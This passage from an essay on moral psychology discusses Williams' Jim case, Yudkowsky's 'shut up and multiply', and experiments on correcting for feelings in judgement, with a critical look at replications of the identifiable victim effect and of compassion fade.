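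The majority's distress fails the test of accuracy, as disgust at a gay couple does, because the neighbours who distress them are harmless. Jim's horror passes, because killing an innocent person is terrible even if he ought to do it. People should not gain a claim against their neighbours by hating them, which is also a good reason not to count the majority's distress as part of the outcome. Anyone who thinks that only wellbeing matters would find it hard to give this reason, because the distress still lowers the majority's wellbeing.

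### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

Utilitarians also accuse people like Jim of caring too much about keeping their own hands clean. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described this as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams argues that the accusation is fair when people care less about others than about being the sort of person who cares about others. Utilitarians can be guilty of this too. A man who abandons a dependant for the general good may care more about his image of himself as a benefactor than about anyone he benefits.

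Jim's refusal to kill is not necessarily self-indulgent. He may say that if someone must kill, at least it will not be him, but he could say that because he is worried about his record or because he is horrified at what he would be doing to the man in front of him. Being horrified would defend his character, but it wouldn't show that he should refuse. If he does refuse, twenty people die whatever his motive, which is the utilitarian's strongest point.

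Williams also argues against teaching people to discount their moral feelings. Supporters of the idea often cite the lapsed Catholic who still feels guilty about missing Mass. But the lapsed Catholic wants to be rid of the guilt altogether, whereas Jim still thinks he is right to be horrified by killing. A utilitarian would generally agree with Jim, since the horror nearly always does good. But Williams doubts that anyone could have this disposition and also set it aside whenever a calculation required it. If he is right, a society that wants people to recoil from killing must accept that they will sometimes refuse to kill when a utilitarian would want them to.

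The mother with the sick child shows that people can sometimes act against a feeling without losing it. But she does so for a few minutes, for the good of the child she feels for. It would be much harder to keep the feeling while routinely acting against it toward people who gained nothing from it.

### Multiplying

Jim can easily feel that twenty deaths are worse than one. With larger numbers, feelings help much less, because they hardly grow as more people are affected. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certainty. But when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most prefer the gamble.

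Yudkowsky recommends a 90% chance of saving 500 people over the certainty of saving 400, whether the choice is described in lives saved or lives lost, because the gamble saves 450 on average. Over 100 such emergencies, gambling would save about 45,000 people and playing safe would save 40,000. He writes that a feeling of discomfort "isn't even a feather in the scales" when a life is at stake, and that people should "shut up and multiply".

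The reversal shows that people's preferences depend on the wording, so they cannot be right both times. It doesn't show which preference is wrong, since someone who chose certainty under both descriptions would at least be consistent. Yudkowsky also needs to assume that each extra life saved is worth as much as the last. He defends this in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* by pointing out that the value of saving one child does not depend on how many children are alive on the other side of the planet. This is persuasive about lives, but the case for treating a 90% chance as worth exactly 90% of a certainty is weaker, at least for a one-time choice, because the argument from 100 emergencies relies on luck evening out over many choices.

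Yudkowsky still gives feelings a role. He thinks all moral reasoning is built from intuitions, and that anyone who deleted them would be left with "a rock". He uses one intuition, that every life counts equally, to correct another. Smart similarly says utilitarians appeal to a feeling of benevolence towards everyone, and that people who follow a rule when breaking it would prevent suffering must answer a charge of heartlessness. Both try to extend sympathy to people who don't happen to arouse it.

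Multiplying corrects feelings about amounts, but Jim's reluctance is about a kind of act. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene report evidence that such feelings can also respond to irrelevant details. In one study of the footbridge case, 31% of people approved of pushing the man to his death, but 59% approved of hitting a switch to drop him to his death through a trapdoor. The other 41% did not approve of using the switch, so physical contact was not the only thing people objected to. Caviola and Greene conclude that psychology cannot show that utilitarianism is correct, but it can weaken some of the intuitions people use against it.

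Yudkowsky limited the argument for multiplying in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that human minds are "corrupted hardware", so an act may seem to benefit others when it does not. Himmler, for instance, told his doctor that greatness had to step over dead bodies to create new life. People may therefore produce better consequences if they do not always reason directly from consequences. Williams stipulates exactly how many people will die if Jim refuses to kill one person, but in real decisions people have to estimate the number, often while somebody is pressing them to act. Even a utilitarian should therefore treat strong revulsion at killing as a reason to check the figures again.

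## Can people correct for a feeling accurately?

Someone who decides that a feeling has swayed a judgement still has to estimate by how much. If they overestimate the effect, they will correct too far and bias the judgement in the opposite direction.

### The error that remains

Suppose the investor rates her acquaintance's honesty from 0 to 100. His merit is the rating she would give if she weighed all her evidence properly, including whatever her liking for him is worth as evidence. Say it is 60. Her liking also pushes the rating by some further amount, *b*, that it does not deserve. To correct for this, she estimates the push and subtracts her estimate, *c*:

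corrected rating = merit + *b* − *c*

The remaining error is therefore *b* − *c*. It disappears only if her estimate is right, however much she wants to be fair.

| Real push (*b*) | Her correction (*c*) | Final rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 10 too high |
| 10 | 4 | 66 | 6 too high |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 too low |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 too low |
| −5 | 10 | 45 | 15 too low |

In the third row she overcorrects and ends up as far from the truth as if she had done nothing. In the fourth she corrects for an influence that never existed. The last row covers feelings that have the opposite of the expected effect, as when a pleasant room made people's own homes look worse by comparison. If a delightful lunch made the man seem dull, subtracting points for the lunch increases the error.

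A correction in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the feeling's actual effect on the judgment. If a feeling raises a rating by 10 points, subtracting any amount less than 20 makes the rating more accurate. But many of these effects may be small. The 1983 weather study implied that mood could shift a rating by about 17 points out of 100, while later replications of mood effects imply about 2.5. If the second figure were true, an investor who believed the first would subtract 17 points from a rating that was 2.5 too high, leaving it 14.5 too low.

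She may also be unsure whether there is any push at all. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10 points or zero. If she always subtracts 10, she will be right half the time and 10 points too low the other half. That is no better than never correcting, which leaves her 10 points too high half the time. If she always subtracts 5, she will be off by 5 points every time, so her average error is the same, but she avoids 10-point errors.

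When people compare candidates, an error matters only if it changes the choice. Suppose an employer likes a candidate whose merit is 60 and feels nothing about the only rival, whose merit is 55. If the warm feeling adds 10 points, the liked candidate scores 70 and rightly gets the job. An employer who subtracts 20 points to correct for the feeling scores the same candidate at 50 and hires the weaker rival.

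### What accurate correction requires

Timothy Wilson, who ran the jam study, and Nancy Brekke reviewed the research on such corrections in 1994. They used the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour that come from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, give the example of Ms Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young African-American lawyer. She immediately finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot find out by examining her impression, because she is not aware of how her mind produced it. She would have the same difficulty if she had warmed to someone who reminded her of herself.

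According to Wilson and Brekke, people can correct accurately only if they meet four conditions:

- They notice that something has influenced their judgement.
- They want to remove the influence.
- They know its direction and size.
- They have enough control over their response to adjust it.

The second condition is easy to overlook. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, people may use information they are supposed to ignore either because they cannot ignore it or because they choose not to. Suppose a judge tells jurors to disregard an intercepted phone call in which the defendant confessed to two killings. Some jurors may be able to disregard it but think it would be wrong to do so. Similarly, the investor may know that her liking for the man affects her judgement of him and see nothing wrong with that.

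The third condition is the hardest to meet. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested it using numbers instead of feelings. They asked 408 students to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students who had seen no number beforehand guessed 219 on average. Others first copied down a high, unrelated identification number and compared it with the number of doctors. The researchers warned some of these students that having a large number in mind raises later estimates and asked them not to let this happen, but their average guesses were still between 487 and 539.

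One group of students made an estimate, averaging 745, before learning about the effect, and then had the chance to change it. They lowered their answers, but not by enough. They knew the direction of the bias and apparently wanted to remove it, but did not know its size. Most people in the study thought the number had affected them very little. Those who reported no effect at all guessed 365, well above the 219 guessed by students who had seen no number.

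Corrections for other influences often go too far instead. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke write that making people aware of an influence sometimes removed it, but that at other times people adjusted too little, too much or not at all.

### Correcting by one's own theory

The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty proposed the flexible correction model as an explanation for these mixed results. They argue that people correct for the bias they believe they have, whether or not they have it. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes the steps. A person must first be willing and able to look for sources of bias, and must find one. They then need a theory of which way the bias shifts their judgement and by how much, and must be willing and able to adjust their judgement to fit the theory. In the error model, *c*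 comes from the person's theory, so it may not match *b*.

People with opposite theories should therefore correct in opposite directions. If the investor thinks a good lunch makes the man seem better, she will lower her opinion of him, but if she thinks it makes him seem dull by comparison, she will raise it. In an unpublished study that Petty and colleagues describe, researchers asked people how they thought noise affects listeners, then played them a persuasive message through static and told them to avoid bias. The more someone believed that noise makes people react badly, the more favourably they rated the message and the speaker.

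The model predicts three kinds of mistake. People may overcorrect for a real bias because they overestimate it, create a bias where there was none, or worsen a bias by mistaking its direction. Chien, Hsiao and colleagues (2019) add in *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements* that the model can explain corrections for feelings that push a judgement in the opposite direction, which some other accounts cannot easily do. But almost any correction fits some theory the person might hold, so researchers can test the model only if they measure or supply that theory beforehand, as they did in the noise study.

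### The disliked speaker

Petty and colleagues tested whether trying to be fair could make a disliked person more persuasive than a liked one. In the first of two experiments, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a man who had worked at the University of Michigan, their rival. In one version he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. The students then read a speech in which he argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The speech gave either strong arguments, such as that graduates of universities with these exams earned higher starting salaries, or weak ones, such as that the exams made students more anxious and so more motivated.

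Just before the students gave their opinions of the exams, half of them were told not to let their view of the speaker influence their answers. The second experiment, with 56 students, used only the strong arguments and a similar instruction. The table shows average support for the exams. In the first experiment, zero is the average of all the students and one unit is roughly a standard deviation. In the second, the scale runs from −16 to 16.

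| | Liked speaker | Disliked speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no instruction | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| First experiment, told to correct | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Second experiment, no instruction | 10.57 | 7.21 |
| Second experiment, told to correct | 9.29 | 11.64 |

The instruction reversed the speakers' effect, making the disliked speaker more persuasive than the liked one. In the first experiment, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, by the same margin with or without the instruction. That margin should have grown if the instruction had made students think harder about the speech, so they seem to have adjusted their answers for the speaker without reconsidering the arguments.

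The second experiment also varied how carefully students read. Some learned that the university might introduce the exams the following year, so they would probably have to take them. Others learned that the change was ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number while reading. With no instruction to correct, support among these distracted students was 12.14 for the liked speaker and 6.00 for the disliked one. Among the careful readers, support was 9.00 and 8.43, respectively, so liking made almost no difference.

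The careful readers therefore had almost nothing to correct. But when the researchers asked them to set aside their feelings about the speaker, they adjusted much as the distracted students did, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the liked one. This is the error in the fourth row of the error table, where a person corrects for a feeling that had no effect. The change also suggests that careful readers had not already been correcting on their own, since the instruction would then have changed little.

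The result is less secure than it sounds. The study split 56 students into eight groups, so each average comes from seven people. Petty and colleagues found that the instruction changed the effect of liking across the whole sample (*p* < 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large less than 2% of the time), but they didn't separately test the reversal among careful readers. The difference between liking's effect on careful readers and its effect on distracted readers was also only marginally significant (*p* < 0.09).

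About halfway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team and virtually ended its chance of a national championship. The researchers analysed the sessions held after the game separately. Students in those sessions reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, whether or not they had been asked to, and the instruction had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for a strong feeling that seems justified. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

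### Moods and faces in politics

Victor Ottati and Linda Isbell found a similar reversal with moods in work published in 1996. They put participants in a good or bad mood while the participants learned about a political candidate, and later asked for their opinions of the candidate. People who knew little about politics judged the candidate more favourably after a good mood than after a bad one, while those who knew a lot did the opposite. Ottati and Isbell argued that the experts could absorb the information easily, so they had enough attention left to notice their mood and correct for it, but they corrected too much.

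The researchers could not assign expertise, so the experts may have differed from the other participants in further ways. The explanation also depends on a correction that nobody observed directly. The experts may instead have expected more of a candidate when they were cheerful, and so been more disappointed.

Hart, Ottati and Krumdick (2011), in *Physical Attractiveness and Candidate Evaluation*, supported the account with two experiments on candidates' looks. Voters usually prefer an attractive candidate to an equally good unattractive one. Political experts who could concentrate corrected for this, which reduced, removed or even reversed the advantage. Voters who were distracted or knew little about politics did not correct. Hart and colleagues conclude that attractive candidates have an advantage in most circumstances, so most voters are more likely to correct too little than too much.

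The people who usually make serious decisions, such as experienced managers and judges, resemble the experts more than the distracted voters. They may be the most able to notice that they like someone, and so the most likely to hold it against that person.

### Evidence that people try to take back

Correction can also go wrong when people learn that they should ignore something they have already taken in. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993), 83 students in Germany listened to tones and wrote down words they heard with them. For some students, several of the words meant "friendly" or "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonourable". The students then heard a story about Thomas, who steals exam questions for a desperate friend, and rated how likeable he was on a nine-point scale.

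Before the story, the researchers reminded half the students of the earlier task by asking a few questions about the tones. Among the students who weren't reminded, those who had heard friendly words rated Thomas at 6.10 on average, and those who had heard dishonourable words rated him at 4.95. Among the reminded students, the average was 5.60 after friendly words and 6.95 after dishonourable ones. Strack and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, though others had found something like it. Strack's team suggests that the reminded students tried to remove the influence of the words and went too far.

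Later research makes the first half of this result doubtful. In 2018, Randy McCarthy and colleagues reported that 22 laboratories had repeated a well-known experiment of this kind, in which hostile words made people see a stranger as more hostile. The words had shifted ratings by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original experiment, but by only 0.08 among the 5,610 participants in the replications. If words have so little influence, any students in Strack's experiment who corrected for them were correcting for almost nothing. Chance could also have produced both the effect and its reversal, since each of Strack's groups had only about 20 students.

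People can apparently overcorrect for a discredited reference letter. *Overcorrection* (2004), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, describes a study in which people compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other had two positive letters and a negative one, which later turned out to be irrelevant. That left the candidates equal on the evidence, but people thought the second was better.

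People may have corrected for the negative letter by more than it had lowered their opinion of the candidate. But they may also have felt sorry for someone nearly harmed by an irrelevant letter, or noticed the positive letters more because of the contrast. Drawing on many studies, the article treats overcorrection as a systematic tendency and argues that it could distort trials, where lawyers often present evidence that others later refute.

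### Less correction for warmth

In most of these experiments, people corrected more for unpleasant influences than for pleasant ones. In the German study, reminding students of the tones raised Thomas's rating by 2.00 points after the dishonourable words but lowered it by only 0.50 after the friendly ones. In the second Ohio State experiment, the instruction raised support by 4.43 points when the speaker was disliked and lowered it by a statistically insignificant 1.28 when he was liked. Hart and colleagues found that voters corrected mainly for unattractiveness, and the discredited letter was negative.

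One possible reason, which Strack and colleagues cite from Robert Wyer and his associates, is that people assume others are generally fairly good. Praise then seems to add little to what they would have thought anyway, while criticism seems to have changed their view a lot. Another possibility is that people worry more about treating someone unfairly than about being too generous. Both explanations fit a mock trial that Strack and colleagues describe, in which jurors who learned that a piece of evidence was invalid changed their verdicts more if it had pointed to the defendant's guilt than if it had pointed to her innocence.

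The Ohio State experiments can't show which of the two feelings needed more correction, because no students read a speech by a neutral speaker. If dislike reduced support for the speaker and liking didn't increase it, correcting only for the dislike was right.

These experiments therefore give more reason to worry about people discounting their dislike than about people discounting their warmth. An investor who receives no advice may correct too little for her liking for the man. But under the flexible correction model, if she reads that charming people are often swindlers, she acquires a theory about warmth and may start to correct for it heavily. None of these experiments tested the effect of that warning.

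### Instructions to be unbiased

Many employers and courts ask people to be unbiased without specifying a bias. In *The smell of bias*, Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998) compared two kinds of warning in three studies with 333 students. Students told that something was biasing their judgement, and that they should correct for it, adjusted their answers every time. Students told to correct if they felt there might be a bias did so only when a possible source was obvious. The result may be unreliable because Stapel later admitted inventing data for other studies, although the journal did not retract this one.

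Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, gave 130 female American students a short conversation in which Ann tells Jim that she is getting Bs and Cs. In one version, he asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor, a question that could be helpful or condescending. Women with traditional views about gender rated him more favourably than women with egalitarian views did. When the instructions asked the women to be logical and adjust for any bias, traditional women rated him less favourably than egalitarian women did. In the other version, Jim rudely suggests an easier subject, and neither the women's views nor the instructions made much difference to the ratings.

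Here too, most of the correction came from one group, the traditional women, who lowered their ratings sharply. The egalitarian women raised theirs by an amount that could easily have been chance. Khan and colleagues suggest that egalitarian women may not regard their views as a bias. They also worry that general instructions could lead people to correct for good attitudes. The effect was modest, with the combination of comment, instruction and attitude explaining about 3% of the variation in ratings beyond the other factors. The experiment shows a reversal, but it can't show which judgement was more accurate because there was no correct rating of Jim.

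*Lay theories and the correction of mood influences on judgments* (Baker, 2016) found no correction at all. It adapted the 1983 study in which students could blame their mood on an unpleasant room. Some of the 293 participants also received an accurate or inaccurate theory of how a bad mood would affect their answers. The flexible correction model predicts that people given the inaccurate theory would adjust in the wrong direction. They did not, but the writing task meant to put people in a bad mood had not affected their answers either. If they did not feel bad, they had no reason to apply the theory. The study is therefore weak evidence against the model and further evidence that effects of mood are hard to reproduce.

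### From the laboratory to grave decisions

In most of these experiments, students gave quick opinions about people they would never meet. Their answers had no consequences, and the instruction to correct often came moments before the question. A juror or an investor has more time, more information and more at stake.

More motivation may not help much, because people can be motivated without knowing how large a bias is. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, offering a prize for the most accurate estimate did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant number, but it did lead people to think the number had affected them less than it affected others. Careful thought can even give a feeling another way to influence a judgement. Petty and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a good mood improved students' opinions of an advertised product whether or not they had reason to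 think hard about it. When they did think hard, the mood also made their thoughts about the product more favourable, and those thoughts then seemed to support their opinion.

Simulated trials are closer to high-stakes decisions, and their results conflict. Schul and Goren, in *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence*, report three experiments in which people who had to ignore a strong testimony adjusted their verdicts more than people who had to ignore a weak one. By contrast, in McCowan's two larger experiments, with 544 and 509 mock jurors, new instructions that appealed to jurors' moral concerns mostly failed to help them disregard prejudicial evidence. The account in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) would predict such variety, because it holds that an instruction works through what jurors already believe about the influence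 they are asked to correct for.

People making grave decisions may therefore correct too little or too much. The experiments do not show how often they overcorrect, or by how much. A four-point correction on a scale about exams does not translate into months of a prison sentence or pounds invested.

People making a high-stakes decision can usually collect more evidence. As Schwarz's theory suggests, they can then rely on that evidence instead of guessing how far to adjust for a feeling. Strack and colleagues call this recomputing the judgement, and it does not require people to know how much the feeling influenced them.

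Recomputing works only if the feeling hasn't changed how the other evidence looks, which it can do. In the first Ohio State experiment, students rated the quality of the same arguments at 6.90 out of 11 when they came from the liked speaker and 6.00 when they came from the disliked one. The investor might similarly find the man's accounts more convincing than they are. She could ask an accountant who has never met him to rate his honesty from the accounts alone. Her liking cannot have influenced that rating, so she doesn't need to correct it, and she can raise it slightly if she thinks her own impression of him is useful evidence.

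## Does discounting sympathy make people less generous?

Discounting sympathy too much can lead to a wrong judgment, and it may also leave someone without help, because sympathy often moves people to give money or show mercy. The main evidence for this risk comes from research on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one specific person than to people described by statistics.

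The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted individual lives with statistical ones in 1968, and many people came to believe that the public would spend more to save someone it could identify. News stories seemed to confirm this. In 1987 the public sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas, and donors later gave over $48,000 to rescue a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) discussed four possible causes of the effect in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* and noted that nobody had tested them.

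Such totals are weaker evidence than they look. Millions of people heard about Jessica, so the fund could have grown large even if each of them was no more generous than someone reading a leaflet about road deaths. To compare the two kinds of appeal, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive one or the other.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein identified victims in only a minimal way. Some participants lost money they had been given, and those who kept theirs could share it. People gave more to a loser whose number the experimenters had already drawn than to one whose number they were about to draw, though givers knew nothing else about either. People also gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, when told that the family who would get the house "has been selected" rather than "will be selected".

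### A lesson about Baby Jessica

If people treat victims inconsistently, teaching them about the inconsistency might help. But they could become consistent by giving less to identified victims rather than more to statistical ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports four studies that tested which would happen.

In Study 1, experimenters paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in a survey about technology. The money came with a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, such as that more than 11 million Ethiopians needed food immediately. Others had a photograph and short description of Rokia, the seven-year-old whose picture the charity worker held up in the park. Before the letter, half the participants read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to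 specific victims, such as Baby Jessica, than to statistics.

Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. After it, they gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people consistent by cutting donations to Rokia by about half. Small and colleagues write that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness."

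The participants also rated their reactions, including how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt. The lesson did not significantly change these ratings, so people may have discounted their sympathy in the strict sense, still feeling it but giving it less weight. The correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55 among those who saw Rokia without the lesson and 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups.

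This evidence is weak. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a real drop in sympathy. Chance alone would also often produce a gap like the one between correlations of 0.55 and 0.34. Two of the five ratings measured whether participants thought they had a responsibility to help and whether they thought giving money was appropriate, rather than how they felt.

The table shows average donations, out of $5, in all four studies.

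| Study | What people read or did first | Gift to Rokia | Gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | The lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 2 | Lesson: people react *more* to specific victims | $1.00 | $1.12 |
| 2 | Lesson: people react *less* to statistics | $1.37 | $1.43 |
| 3 | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Statistics presented with Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
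| 4 | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Study 2 tested whether people who read that others give "more" to specific victims might have taken this to mean "too much" and cut their gifts to please the researchers. All 99 participants received the lesson in one of two wordings, and donations did not differ significantly between the wordings. But with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 50 cents. It also had no group without the lesson, so it could not confirm that the lesson lowers donations.

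The researchers taught no lesson in Study 3, which had 159 participants. People who read Rokia's story together with the statistics donated about a dollar less than those who read only the story. Small and colleagues admit that sympathy may have nothing to do with this difference, because someone who has just read about millions of hungry people may think that $2 would barely help.

Study 4 was meant to rule that out by changing how 165 people were thinking before they saw any appeal. Some did calculations, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia about half as much as the feelings group, but the exercises made no significant difference to gifts to statistical victims. Every group did an exercise, so the study alone cannot show whether arithmetic lowered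 donations or thinking about feelings raised them. The feelings group gave Rokia about as much as people in Studies 1 and 3 had given her without an exercise, which suggests that the arithmetic lowered donations.

Small and colleagues explain the lopsided result by arguing that feelings come quickly and thought can override them, but thought rarely creates a feeling where there was none. They expect the opposite result when people's first reaction is cold. In a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants decided whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their illness. When they could think freely, liberals helped those patients as much as other patients.

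### Uneven sympathy as second best

The money given to Baby Jessica could have saved more lives elsewhere, but the world might not be better if nobody had such favourites. Small and colleagues suggest that uneven sympathy may be a "second best", the economists' term for the best result available when the ideal one is out of reach. Ideally, every dollar would go where it does most good. But if people give generously only to someone they can picture, talking them out of this preference may leave everyone with less.

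Whether they are right depends on two quantities:

good done = amount given × good done per dollar

The lesson in Study 1 cut average donations across both letters from $2.00 to $1.31. To do as much good as before, the smaller donations would need to achieve about 53% more per dollar. Donors can easily make up that difference by moving their money to a better use. Someone who stops paying for one child's expensive operation and buys cheap medicine for fifty children may do far more good, even after cutting the gift by a third. But participants in Study 1 could only give to Save the Children or keep the money, so the lesson reduced their donations without redirecting them.

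This is therefore a good argument against discounting sympathy if the donor then gives nothing, but a much weaker one if the donor discounts sympathy for one child to choose a better charity and then gives to it.

Charities can also avoid the trade-off by using one child's picture to raise money for a general cause, then deciding where to spend it. Giving out of sympathy for that child does little harm if the charity spends the money well, but donors can't judge that from the picture.

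The second-best argument also assumes that sympathy increases total giving. Loewenstein and Small (2007) raise the possibility that sympathy sometimes only moves money from one cause to another. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, people gave enormous sums, much of which was earmarked for the tsunami. Loewenstein and Small suggest that this may have reduced giving to the victims of an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later. It is also unknown whether participants who kept their dollars after the lesson gave them to someone else afterward.

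### The effect in larger samples

All of this assumes that people do give more to identified victims. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the lesson from Study 1 and the combined appeal from Study 3 of *Sympathy and callousness*, using hypothetical donations. They found no identifiable victim effect, so there was nothing for the lesson or the extra statistics to reduce. Whether victims were identified or statistical explained almost none of the variation in what people said they would give, and at most about 0.3%. An online register of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat that paper, and records it as a failure.

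Maier and colleagues also reanalysed a 2016 study by Lee and Feeley, which combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a tiny average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more. The three largest experiments found almost no correlation, including one with 12,802 participants that found 0.004. Averages like Lee and Feeley's are often too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. After allowing for this, Maier and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the evidence was about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did.

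Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower version of the claim in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had asked people in Israel to help pay for life-saving treatment for either one sick child or eight. The total sum needed was the same in both cases, according to *Compassion Fade* (2014). Kogut and Ritov reported that names and pictures raised contributions only when there was one child.

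Majumder and colleagues put a similar case to 2,003 Americans, 1,835 of whom remained after exclusions, and asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. People offered about $3 on average, and neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a significant difference. The one clear exception was that people offered less to identified children described as Russian, the kind of partiality Bloom criticizes. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered the full amount.

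Other recent work suggests that identifying a victim affects people's feelings more than their giving. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying a child generally made people report stronger emotion but did not make them willing to donate more. In one experiment, people read either a description of a hospital's work or a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer. Those who read the letter felt more emotion but offered less money. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between appeals about one victim and about many.

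Participants in the study by Small and colleagues had five real dollar bills, whereas those in both 2024 replications had imaginary money. Imaginary money is easier to give away, so the replications might have missed an effect that depends on real sacrifice. This is a fair reason to want a large replication with real donations. It is a weaker objection to the reanalysis, which drew on the same literature that had made the effect famous.

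The fall from $2.83 to $1.36 is therefore a result from about 60 people that nobody has reproduced. A name and a photograph probably raise donations very little in most appeals. If so, donors who discount the sympathy these arouse will give about as much as before. But someone whose only reason to give is sympathy will still give less if they discount it without finding another reason. The experiments don't show how many donors this describes.

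### Thinking before giving

Reflection may also make people less generous, even without any lesson about bias. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, tested this with 245 students in Israel and 655 people, mostly students, in Sweden. Participants entered a raffle for prizes worth about $30 and said how much they would donate if they won. They read about either one child with cancer or eight, with names, ages and photographs.

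Some participants decided straight away. The researchers told others to consider the decision well and rely only on rational considerations. A third group had to rate how much four considerations should count, including their own empathy and the number of children in need. The table combines the two kinds of deliberation because their results were broadly similar. Amounts are in shekels (out of 100) and kronor (out of 250), and the last column is the simple average of the two appeals.

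| | One child | Eight children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, no instruction | 65.0 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| Israel, told to deliberate | 46.6 | 52.1 | 49.3 |
| Sweden, no instruction | 130.5 | 121.4 | 126.0 |
| Sweden, told to deliberate | 111.4 | 132.5 | 122.0 |

Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation lowers generosity, since it reduced gifts to the single child without significantly increasing gifts to the group of eight children. But in both countries, gifts to the group rose by more than half as much as gifts to the single child fell. Only the fall in Israel was statistically significant, though the rise there came close (*p* = 0.076). Averaged over the two appeals, deliberation cut donations by about 5% in Israel and 3% in Sweden, well within what chance would produce. The results fit a simpler description, that deliberation made people treat one child and eight children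 more alike and left the total about the same.

Equal gifts to one child and to eight still seem odd if every child matters equally, and asking people to rate how important the number of children was did not fix this. Unit asking may do more. Fund-raisers first ask donors how much they would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help the whole group. In several of the experiments on victim identifiability, this raised the amount people offered without changing the emotion they reported. It may work partly as the irrelevant number did in the phone-book study, by giving people a number to start from. It is still a counterexample to the idea that only feelings can make people generous.

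### Holding compassion back

Small and colleagues assume that statistics fail to move people because large groups arouse little feeling. Psychologists use "compassion fade" or "the collapse of compassion" for the decline in feeling and helping as the number of victims grows. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed that people could feel a great deal for large groups but hold the feeling back because they expect it to be overwhelming or expensive. If so, many people discount sympathy without being told to, and their lack of feeling about a famine doesn't show that it matters less.

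As a preliminary check, they asked 61 students how costly it would be to help either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight. They then ran three experiments.

In Experiment 1, 120 students read about one child or eight and rated their compassion. Half knew they would later be asked how much they would donate. Those who did not expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected it felt slightly less for eight, but the difference was not significant. The clearest result was that expecting the question lowered compassion for the eight children and made no difference to compassion for the one.

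Experiment 2 measured how upset 60 students felt, second by second, while they looked at pictures of one, four or eight children for a minute. The students also filled in a questionnaire about how well they control their emotions. Those who controlled them well were less upset by the larger groups, while the others showed no significant difference. Among students with good control, distress over the larger groups stayed low throughout instead of rising and then falling, so Cameron and Payne think that people prevent the feeling from developing rather than push it down afterwards.

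In Experiment 3, the researchers asked some of the 112 students to stay detached and unemotional and others to let their feelings come. The detached students were less upset by eight children than by one. The students who let themselves feel showed no significant difference.

This is the strongest of the three designs because the researchers themselves varied whether people suppressed their feelings. But among people who saw the same number of children, the instruction to stay detached made no significant difference to how upset they were, whether they had seen one child (*p* = 0.89) or eight (*p* = 0.32). The evidence for suppression comes from more complicated comparisons, such as how the gap between one child and eight changed over the minute.

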